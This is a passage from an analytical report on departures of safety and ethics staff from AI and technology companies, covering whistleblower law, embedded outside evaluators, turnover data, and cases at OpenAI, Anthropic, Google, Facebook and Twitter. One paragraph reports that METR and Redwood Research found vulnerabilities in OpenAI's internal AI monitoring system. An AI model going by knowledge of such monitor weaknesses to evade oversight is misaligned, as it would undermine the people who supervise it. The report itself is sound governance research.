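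California addressed part of the gap with SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI systems that took effect in January 2026. It bars developers from punishing covered employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if no other law has been broken. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. It also protects employees who report that a developer has violated SB 53 itself.

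The employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. The developer may not use a contract to prevent such reports, so an agreement like OpenAI's old one could not stop her from going to the attorney general. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person who used it monthly updates on its response to the report.

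An employee who sues over retaliation must first show that her protected report contributed to the company's decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision for legitimate reasons. If its motives were mixed, it can't win simply by pointing to a minor policy breach it found after she made the report.

But the protection is narrow. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which describes many safety staff but few ethics staff. It normally wouldn't cover an objection to sexual content in a chatbot, or a report by a product engineer who happened to notice a dangerous fault. The law also doesn't list journalists or independent evaluators such as METR among the people an employee may report to. This provision wouldn't protect a researcher for warning METR about a danger,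 but it would protect her for giving the same warning to the attorney general.

In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, with support from both parties. It would protect people who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law or a failure to respond to a substantial danger from AI. They could complain to the Department of Labor and later go to court, with remedies that include getting the job back and double back pay. Employers could not make them sign these rights away. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

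When a company lists on a stock exchange, its employees gain some federal protection, even without a new AI law. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. An Anthropic employee who believed the company was misleading investors about the safety of its models could now rely on the Act. But she would have to present the problem as deception, and a company may still take a risk that it has described honestly to investors.

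None of these laws requires managers to act on a warning, so they give an employee more hope of changing the firm only if someone listens to her report. Legal protection is also slow. Getting her job back after two years in court does little for a researcher whose field has moved on, and most specialists with scarce skills would take another job instead.

### Evaluators from outside

An outside evaluator can report a danger without risking a salary or shares in the company, so the company depends less on the courage of its own staff. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like that of employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in the evaluators' reports but cannot veto the reports.

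OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with the evaluation and research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Korbak and colleagues had feared that the company would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or restrict outside auditors. The work with METR is continuing, but whether auditors are restricted depends on what they are allowed to see.

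In an earlier trial, from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, tested the system that OpenAI used to monitor its AI internally. METR reported vulnerabilities in the historical version it examined. OpenAI replied that it had fixed those that affected the system in use, but EconoTimes noted that METR had not checked this. Employees might have found the same faults, but an outside report is harder for managers to ignore and gives worried staff something they can cite without leaking.

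The comparison with bank examiners makes the arrangement look more independent than it is. Bank examiners have legal powers, and a bank can't send them away because it dislikes their findings, whereas METR is inside Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. An evaluator that wants to keep its access has some reason to be tactful, as does an employee who wants to keep her job.

Evaluators also need employees who will help them understand what they are looking at. Korbak did this for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and his dismissal removed someone who knew both the system and the investigators. If employees like him become afraid to speak candidly, evaluators may have access to a company's offices but not know which questions to ask.

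The companies' pay can also attract evaluators from outside organisations. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research before he joined OpenAI, and Wang had led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Such moves bring experienced people into a company's safety work, but the organisations they leave must find replacements while offering much lower salaries.

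## Departures from AI safety teams: numbers, reasons and destinations

OpenAI has dismissed a few of its safety staff, but many more have resigned. The reasons they gave and where they went provide a first test of whether principled employees leave AI companies sooner than their colleagues do.

### The founders of Anthropic

On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced the departure of Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research. About a dozen colleagues left around the same time to found or join Anthropic, including the executive who oversaw the safety and policy teams, the policy director and the head of the group that studied how models work internally. The parting sounded friendly. In a statement in *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, Altman thanked Amodei and his co-founders and looked forward to "a collaborative relationship with them for years to come".

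Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes a much later and less friendly account, from a New Yorker article, of the negotiations before Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019. Amodei had given Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The top demand concerned a clause in OpenAI's charter that committed it to stop competing with a careful rival, and start helping it, if the rival came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. Altman agreed, but as the deal was closing, Amodei found that the deal let Microsoft block any merger. By this account, Altman denied that the provision existed, even though Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman says he does not remember this. Amodei stayed at OpenAI for about a year and a half after that argument.

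Many safety researchers also stayed. OpenAI's main alignment team, which worked on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, had seven members at the time. Apparently none went to Anthropic, and four remained at OpenAI. The team's leader, Paul Christiano, set up a nonprofit and later became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. OpenAI then hired others who worried about the same risks, including Leike and Kokotajlo, and the way those two left in 2024 suggests that the company had not replaced its principled staff with indifferent ones.

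### Superalignment and the departures of 2024

When OpenAI set up the superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, to be used over four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, found the promise vague. One source said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

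About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received close to 20%. The team had to compete for computing power in the company's quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra processors between budgets. Tech Brew, citing the New Yorker, puts the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. On the loosest reading of the promise, the full 20% was not due until the fourth year, so even this share would have been on schedule when OpenAI closed the team, long before then.

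Kahn's sources also said the team was hurt by the loss of Sutskever, who voted to remove Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman got his job back. They said he had been the only member with enough standing to win computing power for the team. Five said the team's problems grew worse after the boardroom fight, although another said the problems had been there from the start.

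This is the closest the public record comes to showing how one departure might cause another. If the five sources are right, the team lost influence when it lost Sutskever, which would have lowered its members' belief in reform (k in the threshold model). This effect is separate from the desire for like-minded colleagues, which b measures. Sutskever formally remained an employee for another six months, so a list of resignation dates would date the cause six months too late.

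Sutskever and Leike announced their resignations in the same week of May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other groups. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for some time, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever, by contrast, said he was confident that OpenAI's AGI would be safe and do good (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). His polite statement is weak evidence of his views, because critics could lose their shares under the exit agreements OpenAI used at the time.

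Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and agreed that safety work had to improve with each new model. They wanted it to involve more testing of models under development and less theorising about future ones. OpenAI also defended moving the researchers into its wider research arm. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took that defence seriously but thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. A safety researcher who works beside the people building a model may influence it more than one in a separate team. But without a separate team, nobody has the specific job of defending a budget for long-term work.

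Leike joined Anthropic, and Sutskever founded a start-up, Safe Superintelligence. In August, another OpenAI co-founder, John Schulman, also moved to Anthropic. Fortune (2024) called his departure particularly notable because Anthropic was one of OpenAI's biggest competitors. Schulman said he wanted to concentrate on alignment and that OpenAI's leaders had supported such work. He soon left for Thinking Machines, a start-up led by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief. *John Schulman leaves OpenAI for Anthropic* reports that he described the new opportunity as "extremely compelling". His two moves look more like the career choices of a sought-after researcher than a form of protest.

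### Kokotajlo's count

Kokotajlo told Vox that he quit because he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership" and its ability to handle AGI responsibly. By his figures, about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained, which implies that about 14 (47%) had left. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) lists ten others who left, including Sutskever, Leike and Schulman.

Goldman's article does not explain how Kokotajlo chose the 30. He had left four months before he gave the figures, and he was estimating in round numbers. The 14 may include the two researchers OpenAI dismissed in April. They may also include people who moved to unrelated work inside the company, although the article describes all 14 as having left. It is also unclear whether the 16 include anyone hired after the departures began.

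He said he could not speak for everyone who left, but he suspected that most shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to building AGI and was not ready for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks, and said that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what it published. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial.

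Goldman also cited prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li, who thought the danger was overhyped and AGI was decades away. Even a principled employee who agreed with them would have had no reason to resign over AGI. The people in Kokotajlo's group worked on the risks of AGI, so a high rate of departure among them could reflect their beliefs about the technology as much as their willingness to make sacrifices.

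Kokotajlo does not fit the simplest version of the argument, in which the most principled person leaves first. He had considered resigning before the boardroom crisis of November 2023, stayed until April 2024, and later wished he had left sooner. He did not regret joining, because he thought he had probably made a positive difference.

### Brundage, Adler and the AGI Readiness team

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI's executives and board on their readiness for AGI, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years. He gave several reasons in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. The company's limits on what he could publish had become too restrictive for him, although he thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write them. He wanted to be less biased, and to be seen as less biased, when advising on policy. He had already told the executives and the board much of what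 he thought OpenAI needed to do.

He wrote that neither OpenAI, nor any other leading AI company, nor the world was ready for AGI. But he thought that in many or most cases people should take jobs at OpenAI, especially in safety and security. He wanted to do policy research, which he thought outsiders could often do better. He was as concerned as many protesters, but his decision to leave depended on the kind of work he did.

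OpenAI broke up the AGI Readiness team when Brundage left. Its economists moved under the new chief economist, and the others joined various teams. A colleague who had worked closely with him on policy resigned soon afterwards. She told the staff that, with him and the team gone, she could not see a place to continue her work, and that the loss of so many people who had shaped the company's culture had unsettled her. His departure seems to have contributed to hers, though the closure of the team might have been enough to make her leave even if he had stayed.

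Steven Adler, a safety researcher, left OpenAI late in 2024 after four years but did not announce it until January 2025 (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). He called the race to build AGI "a very risky gamble" and said that even a company that wanted to be careful could feel pressure to speed up when others cut corners. Moving to a more careful rival would not solve that problem, since the rival would be in the same race.

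### The departures of 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, announced his resignation in a post dated 9 February 2026, which Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reproduced. In his letter, he warned that "the world is in peril" but mentioned several connected crises besides AI and gave no clear reason for leaving. He wrote that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, and he planned to study poetry. Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his research and that he was neither its head of safety nor in charge of its safeguards in general.

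Two days later, Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist who had spent two years at OpenAI, announced her resignation in a New York Times essay about the company's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She wrote that users had told the chatbot about their health, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had no ulterior motive. OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and keep them from affecting the chatbot's answers, but she expected the money at stake to give the company strong incentives to break its own rules. Her objection was to a product, and was closer to the concerns of ethics staff than to fears about AGI.

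The same week, Platformer reported that OpenAI had closed its Mission Alignment team, which had taken over some of Brundage's projects. The team had seven members, according to Tech Brew. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, said the team's research was "wrapping up" and became the company's "chief futurist".

| OpenAI team | Closed | Members | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | May 2024 | About 25 after its leaders left | Members moved to other research groups |
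| AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Not public | Economists moved to the chief economist, others to various teams |
| Mission Alignment | February 2026 | 7 | The leader became "chief futurist" |

A company can close a safety team and still keep most of its members. It can also reassign a team's leader, as OpenAI did in July 2024 when it moved Aleksander Mądry from head of its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, to research on AI reasoning. Such decisions matter to the first claim mainly because they can persuade the remaining staff that they have no future in safety work at the company.

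In October 2026, David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, explained in The Atlantic why he had quit. According to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), he wrote that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, but that this no longer worked now that AI was so capable. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, which plan slowly and use layers of backup so that one mistake cannot cause a disaster. He also described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who tried to make good choices. OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models.

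Other companies' safety teams have had less publicity. At Google, the best-known case is Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who left in 2023 and began to warn the public about the dangers of AI. At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, two co-founders resigned within a day of each other in February 2026, by which point half of the founders had left. Their farewells were amicable and Musk attributed some departures to a reorganisation, so there is little reason to count them as protests. Because some companies get more publicity than others, it is risky to conclude that safety staff leave OpenAI more often than they leave its rivals.

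### Reasons and destinations

The table puts the main cases together. It covers people who became news, so it cannot show how common each reason is.

| Who left | Company and date | Main reason given | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | OpenAI, 2020–21 | None at the time; Amodei later described a broken commitment | Founded Anthropic |
| Sutskever | OpenAI, 2024 | No complaint | Founded Safe Superintelligence |
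| Leike | OpenAI, 2024 | Protest over priorities | Anthropic |
| Kokotajlo | OpenAI, 2024 | Lost trust in its leaders | A nonprofit |
| Schulman | OpenAI, 2024 | To concentrate on alignment | Anthropic, then Thinking Machines |
| Brundage | OpenAI, 2024 | Publishing limits and independence | Planned a nonprofit |
| Adler | OpenAI, 2024 | Fear of the pace of AI development | None announced with his exit |
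| Sharma | Anthropic, 2026 | Not clear | Planned to study poetry |
| Hitzig | OpenAI, 2026 | Protest over advertising | None announced with her exit |
| Robinson | OpenAI, 2026 | Protest over lack of care | None announced with his exit |

Only Leike, Kokotajlo, Hitzig and Robinson clearly left in protest at something their employer was doing. Adler complained about the whole industry. Brundage wanted freedoms that few companies would give anyone, and his colleague lost her team. Nobody in the table cited a better-paid job, but people rarely do so in public.

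New York Magazine's October 2026 interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind give a similarly mixed picture. The Chinese business site Huxiu summarised the interviews in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* ("Why are top AI researchers defecting from their own companies?", 2026). Some of the eight feared that people would lose control of the technology, some objected to military work, and some thought they could study job losses better from outside. Huxiu observed that they had known about the dangers before they joined, and that some had joined because of them. They had since lost trust in the companies. In the model's terms, their belief in reform had collapsed, but their principles had not grown stronger.

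Four of the ten rows in the table show moves to another company that builds advanced AI or intends to. Leike's move to Anthropic, for example, took a principled researcher from OpenAI to a rival. Moves of this kind could leave the industry as principled as before while widening the differences between companies. Other leavers take their skills outside the companies, for example to AVERI, an auditing organisation that former employees founded. A move to a trusted rival may not last. Jacob Coxon, a capability researcher, left OpenAI for Anthropic in May 2026 and left the industry four months later.

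### How often everyone else leaves

AI researchers often change jobs even when they have no complaints. By the time Schulman resigned, only three of OpenAI's eleven founders remained.

The most recent large data set comes from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical staff. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported the firm's analysis of 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies, compiled from public information in August 2026. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reported an older analysis by SignalFire, a venture capital firm, of how many recent recruits each company had kept.

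| Company | Arrivals per departure (Zeki) | Average annual growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki) | Retention of staff hired over the previous two years (SignalFire, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 67% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | Not reported | 64% |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | 78% |

The ratio of arrivals to departures depends on hiring as well as on leaving. If two firms each lose ten people, but one hires 220 and the other 57, their ratios are 22 and 5.7.

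The ratio and the growth rate together give a rough estimate of how many people leave. If Anthropic starts a year with 100 technical staff and grows by 152%, it has a net gain of 152 people. With 22 arrivals for each departure, the net gain per departure is 21, so about seven people must have left (152 divided by 21). The same calculation for OpenAI gives about 21 people (97 divided by 4.7). By this estimate, OpenAI lost staff about three times as fast as Anthropic, relative to its size at the start of the year, rather than the four times implied by the ratios alone. The estimate assumes that both companies grew in 2025 at their average rate since 2022.

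This calculation does not work for DeepMind, because its ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. With 27% annual growth, a ratio of 12 implies two or three departures a year for every 100 people, and a ratio of 2 implies 27.

Anthropic's figures are what one would expect if staff who cared about safety trusted it more than its rivals. SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as in the opposite direction, and almost 11 times as likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic as the reverse. But engineers may also have been attracted to Anthropic because it was a successful young company whose shares were rising in value and whose models were popular with programmers. Its growth of 152% in a year also means that at least 60% of the staff at the end of the year would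 have joined during it, and so had little time to become disillusioned.

The departures from DeepMind are another reason for caution. Of the people who left in the year before August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Current and former employees told Nolan about large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. Some researchers disliked the shift from open-ended science to commercial products, and a stricter publication policy that could delay sensitive papers by six months. Brundage made a similar complaint about publishing, but at DeepMind it came from scientists in general, not safety staff in particular.

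The team behind AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has lost almost the same share of its members as Kokotajlo counted at OpenAI. The AlphaFold2 paper lists 29 authors, and 13 of them (45%) have since left DeepMind, though nobody describes the team as leaving for reasons of conscience. These departures took place over about five years, while most of those at OpenAI happened within a year.

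SignalFire's figures allow a rough check on whether that was unusually fast. OpenAI's 67% retention could mean that a third of recruits leave within two years, or about 18% a year. It could also mean that a third of everyone hired in the past two years had already left, after about a year on average, which implies a rate nearer 35%. Over the first eight months of 2024, a group of 30 people would lose about four members at the lower rate and seven or eight at the higher one. Kokotajlo counted 14 departures. Even at the higher rate, which gives each person about a 25% chance of leaving in that time, 14 or more would leave in fewer than one in a hundred cases if they decided independently.

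So OpenAI's AGI safety staff probably left faster than its other employees in 2024. The odds make this look more certain than it is, because colleagues often leave together and the group drew attention for its many departures. SignalFire's data are also from the following year and cover all recent recruits, who may have been less free to leave than researchers with years of vested shares. Even if the difference is real, it comes from one company in the months after a failed attempt to remove its chief executive, when people on the losing side had special reasons to leave.

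### Leaving faster or choosing a better employer

Neither Zeki nor SignalFire separates safety staff from other employees or measures how principled employees are. Zeki also leaves out managers and non-technical staff, so its figures would probably miss people such as Brundage. Neither set of figures can show whether the more concerned employees at a company leave sooner than the less concerned. Both show many employees moving between the companies, but most of these moves would probably happen even if nobody had any moral objections.

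Current evidence makes it plausible that the more principled safety staff left OpenAI in 2024, but it doesn't establish that this happens at AI companies in general. The people who left in protest seem to have been sincere, and at least some of them gave up a great deal. But several of the most prominent leavers went to companies they preferred, as one would expect from Hirschman's argument about alternatives. They may have cared no more about safety than the colleagues who stayed, and left because they had a better offer from a company they trusted.

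Employers could settle much of this with their own records, which show when people joined and left, what they worked on, what shares they would forfeit by leaving, and whether they resigned or lost their jobs. Comparing safety staff with other researchers of similar seniority, pay and length of service would show whether safety staff leave faster. The kind of survey needed to test the threshold model would then show whether the most principled people in each group leave first.

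Outsiders could run a cruder version of this study by listing everyone who published a safety paper at one of these companies before 2023, matching each of them to a colleague who had published only on making models more capable, and following both through public career profiles. They would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 15% and 25% leaving in a year. That is far more than the 30 in Kokotajlo's count and would mean pooling several companies.

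Where safety researchers go would matter as much as the rate at which they leave. If they left quickly but mostly took safety jobs at one or two rivals, the most likely explanation would be that they trusted those companies more. If they went mainly to nonprofits, universities or work unrelated to AI, while their matched colleagues moved between AI companies, the difference would be much harder to explain without conscience as a motive.

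## Ethics and content-safety teams at Google, Facebook and Twitter

Most departures from AI safety teams are too recent to show what happens to a team after its critics leave, but three cases at other technology firms are older. Google removed the leaders of its AI ethics team in 2020 and 2021, Facebook dissolved its civic integrity team in December 2020, and Twitter lost most of its staff after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. The relevant staff at Facebook and Twitter worked on content safety, which covers harms such as harassment, incitement and election misinformation on social networks.

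As with Brundage's colleague at OpenAI, it is hard to tell whether the earlier exits or the management decisions behind them caused the later resignations at these firms.

### Google's Ethical AI team

Google's Ethical AI team began in 2017, when two colleagues asked Margaret Mitchell to manage them. Alex Hanna, a researcher on the team, said it existed because Mitchell had pushed for it, according to BloombergQuint's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*. Timnit Gebru, who had helped show that facial recognition was less accurate for women and people of colour, later joined as co-lead despite some reservations about Google. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that others in the field envied the team for its work, which often challenged mainstream AI practice.

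Gebru's exit began with a paper on whether language models could be too big and could worsen prejudice. In late November 2020, according to Simonite in Wired, an executive ordered her to retract the paper or take her name off it. Gebru gave Google conditions for staying. She also emailed an internal list for women and their allies, accusing the company of paying lip service to diversity and telling them to stop writing documents about it "because it doesn't make a difference". Platformer published the email in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*.

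Google and Gebru disagree about whether she resigned. According to VentureBeat, Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that Gebru had said she would leave and work out an end date if Google did not meet her conditions, and that the company accepted her decision. Dean also said that she had submitted the paper for review only a day before its deadline, when Google required two weeks. Gebru says Google fired her. By her account in Fortune (2020), her managers called the email "inconsistent with the duties of a manager" and ended her employment immediately. Even if Dean is right that she resigned, Google decided when she left, so researchers who sort exits into resignations and dismissals would have trouble classifying hers.

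Mitchell then ran an automated search of emails for evidence that Google had discriminated against Gebru. In February 2021, Google announced a restructuring of its AI ethics teams and dismissed Mitchell the next day, according to Tech Brew's *Google Fires Another AI Ethics Leader* (2021). The company said she had broken its code of conduct and security rules.

More than 2,600 Google employees signed a letter supporting Gebru, but only a few are publicly known to have left over her treatment. AI News (2021) reported in early February that some prominent staff had left, including David Baker, an engineering director for user safety who had been at Google for 16 years. He wrote that Gebru's exit had extinguished his desire to stay. Baker worked outside her team, so he was probably reacting more to what he had learned about Google than to the loss of a close colleague. In the threshold model,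 his belief in reform (k) had fallen.

Grant, Eidelson and Bass (2021) reported that Samy Bengio resigned in April 2021 to pursue other opportunities. He had managed both women, who considered him an ally. In the February restructuring, Google had moved the rest of the Ethical AI team to Marian Croak, a vice-president. According to Silicon Republic, her new centre managed ten teams and reported directly to Dean. Bengio soon moved to Apple. The reorganisation alone might explain his exit, since a manager who loses much of his group has a reason to leave.

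In February 2022, Hanna and a software engineer, Dylan Baker, left Google to join the research institute that Gebru had founded two months earlier (*Engadget's Two more AI ethics researchers follow Timnit Gebru out of Google (2022)*). Hanna published a farewell essay describing Google as a "racialized organization". They had stayed for 14 months after Gebru's exit, so her departure alone had not been enough to make them leave. By founding the institute, she gave them a better alternative to Google. The threshold model leaves out this effect because it treats outside jobs as fixed. Similarly, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which later gave Leike somewhere to go.

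The Ethical AI team continued within Croak's centre. In May 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported that she planned to double Google's AI ethics staff to 200 people. The roughly 100 recruits would have outnumbered the people known to have left many times over, but they would have joined knowing how Google had treated Gebru and Mitchell.

### Facebook's civic integrity team

Facebook's civic integrity team worked on election interference, political misinformation and incitement. Former members told Time in 2021 that the team had an informal oath to put the public's interest before Facebook's, and that its leader, Samidh Chakrabarti, often referred to it. Taking an oath requires no sacrifice, but this one suggests that the team believed it answered to more than its employer.

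A month after the 2020 presidential election, Facebook dissolved its civic-integrity team and reassigned the members. Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice-president of integrity, later said the company had merged the team into a larger central one so that its election work could help with other problems, such as health misinformation. OpenAI defended breaking up its superalignment team in much the same way.

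Chakrabarti took a leave of absence and left the company in 2021. Frances Haugen, a product manager on the team, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that when Facebook broke up the team, she stopped trusting it to invest enough to keep its platform from being dangerous. She nevertheless stayed until May 2021 and copied thousands of pages of internal documents, which she gave to regulators and journalists. An outsider who knew only that she stayed might have concluded that she accepted the decision.

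Sahar Massachi and Jeff Allen, who had done integrity work at Facebook, founded the Integrity Institute in 2021 as a professional body for people who do similar work at any company. There is no public record of where all the members of Facebook's civic integrity team went, so nobody can say whether the most committed were the ones who left the company.

Facebook dissolved the team for all its members on the same day, and that decision could explain the known exits without one departure prompting another. Haugen told the US Senate in October 2021 that Facebook struggled to recruit and so understaffed its projects, which led to scandals that made recruiting harder still. A firm could become less principled this way even if none of its existing staff resigned.

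### Twitter after the change of owner

At Twitter, most people had no choice about leaving. The table gives approximate figures from press reports in 2022.

| Date in 2022 | What happened | Number who left | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October | Musk completed the purchase and dismissed top executives | A handful | Musk |
| 4 November | Mass lay-offs | 3,700 of 7,500 employees | Musk |
| 9–10 November | The heads of trust and safety, security, privacy and compliance resigned | 4 | The employees |
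| 12 November | Twitter cut outside contractors, including content moderators | 4,400 of 5,500 contractors | Musk |
| 17 November | Musk's ultimatum to the remaining employees expired | 1,200 employees | The employees, under a deadline |

On these figures, Twitter had dismissed about three-quarters of the employees who were gone by late November. Yoel Roth, who led trust and safety, said the lay-offs of 4 November cut about 15% of his group, compared with about half of the company. Twitter needed his group for the congressional elections four days later. The lay-offs removed nearly all of a separate ethics team that studied bias in Twitter's algorithms.

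Roth resigned six days after the lay-offs. He wrote in The New York Times that a company whose owner sets policy by edict has little need for staff who develop it in a principled way. His replacement, Ella Irwin, resigned in June 2023, around the time Musk publicly called one of her team's decisions a mistake. She took the job knowing that Roth had left, so his absence is unlikely to be why she resigned. It is more likely that both left because Musk overrode them.

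Under the ultimatum, employees had to commit to "long hours at high intensity" or leave with three months' pay. About a third of those still at Twitter left. Some may have left because they objected to what the company was becoming, but the choice also depended on whether people had young children, other job offers or a work visa tied to their employer. Because everyone faced the same deadline, it is impossible to tell who influenced whom. An employee who expected most of her team to leave had a reason to go with them, as in the threshold model when people foresee the whole sequence of departures.

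Twitter, by then renamed X, later told Australia's online safety regulator that its trust and safety staff, including contractors, had fallen by 30%, from 4,062 to 2,849, between Musk's purchase of the company and May 2023. The number of engineers in that group fell by 80%, from 279 to 55. Musk told the BBC in April 2023 that Twitter's whole workforce had shrunk from just under 8,000 to about 1,500, also a fall of about 80%. The number of safety engineers therefore fell at about the same rate as the workforce as a whole. These totals do not show that conscience made safety engineers more likely to resign, but they combine dismissals with resignations and so could hide such an effect.

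### Volunteers, burnout and turnover

The people in these cases made the news mostly because they were senior or in open conflict with their employer. Interview studies give a better idea of ordinary ethics work, although they rely on people who were willing to talk. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations in late 2019. Fourteen worked on their projects alone, and 11 volunteered on top of their official jobs. Some volunteers had trouble getting credit for this work in performance reviews. In several cases, a firm created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a system that was about to launch.

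Employees who volunteer for ethics work can stop doing it without leaving the company, and some of their colleagues may never start. A count of resignations would miss both groups. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners and found several in which people chose other work because it came with more time, staff and support.

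Deng and colleagues also found that many studies described ethics teams as severely understaffed and blamed this for burnout, because people took on work beyond their formal roles to keep projects going. The most committed employees probably take on the most extra work. If so, exhaustion could drive out principled employees first without any of them resigning in protest, and they might truthfully give tiredness as their only reason in exit interviews.

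The studies offer little evidence on how often ethics workers leave. Rakova and colleagues noticed signs of stress in some interviews and reported that some participants had left their organisations by October 2020, but did not say how many or why. Participants had been with their employers for an average of nearly five and a half years, but two of the 26 had been there for decades. If those two had each served 20 years, the other 24 would average about four. A sample mostly of current employees also misses people who quit early.

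Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, partly avoided this problem by including people who had left ethics work within the previous three years. They interviewed 26 professionals at eight companies between February and July 2023, half of them from social media firms. Several lost their jobs in lay-offs before the study began or after their interviews. One participant said a team's work could be "wiped out overnight". Another said a company had laid off a senior ethics employee and then informally asked a volunteer to continue some of the work. Much of the turnover participants described therefore resulted from cost-cutting, so it is weak evidence about who would have chosen to leave.

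### Who bears the risk of objecting

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) describes a departure in which conscience played a clearer part. Dave, a pseudonym, had started the AI ethics work at his company. He realised that if a serious problem came to light near a product's launch, he would have to be the whistleblower, and he had no protection. He left before that happened. Dave left because he expected to object and to suffer for it, whereas in the threshold model people leave because they dislike taking part in harm.

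Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom worked mainly on ethics. They found that companies praised ethics in general but gave nobody the authority to delay a product on ethical grounds. Anyone who raised a problem had to persuade a product manager whose promotion might depend on launching on time. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics workers relied on, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

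Several participants also said that people from marginalised groups faced more pressure, and many mentioned Gebru as a warning. One woman thought such people were often the most invested in the work because they had experienced discrimination. If she is right, the people with the strongest reasons to object also face the greatest risk when they do, and more of them will leave or keep quiet.

The sample probably understates how afraid employees are to speak. Many of the more than 150 people the researchers contacted declined because of confidentiality agreements, legal advice or worries about privacy. Ali and colleagues also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology firms whether their companies had a responsible AI team. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team. The sample is tiny, but losing a team that product managers have never heard of would not change the products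 much.

### The ethics work that survives

Ethics workers who wanted results learned to present their concerns as product, legal or publicity problems. A participant in Ali and colleagues' study said she rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them "make a better product". Ahlawat and colleagues found that three arguments worked: the law requires the change, users will like the product more, or the company is already in a public crisis. One participant said that a single lawyer who called something a legal requirement could override any amount of disagreement from executives.

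Concerns that fit none of these arguments usually led to no action. A product manager who worked on fairness said that when there was no near-term legal risk and the product would suffer significantly, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road". Another participant's team had worked on making AI systems easier to explain until the company moved it to legal compliance. The participant felt that the team now served the business rather than the people who would use its products.

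A team can therefore do less about harm even if its members care as much as before. The company would then behave worse without any change in who works there, so the third claim about adverse selection could seem true even though selection did not cause the worse behavior.

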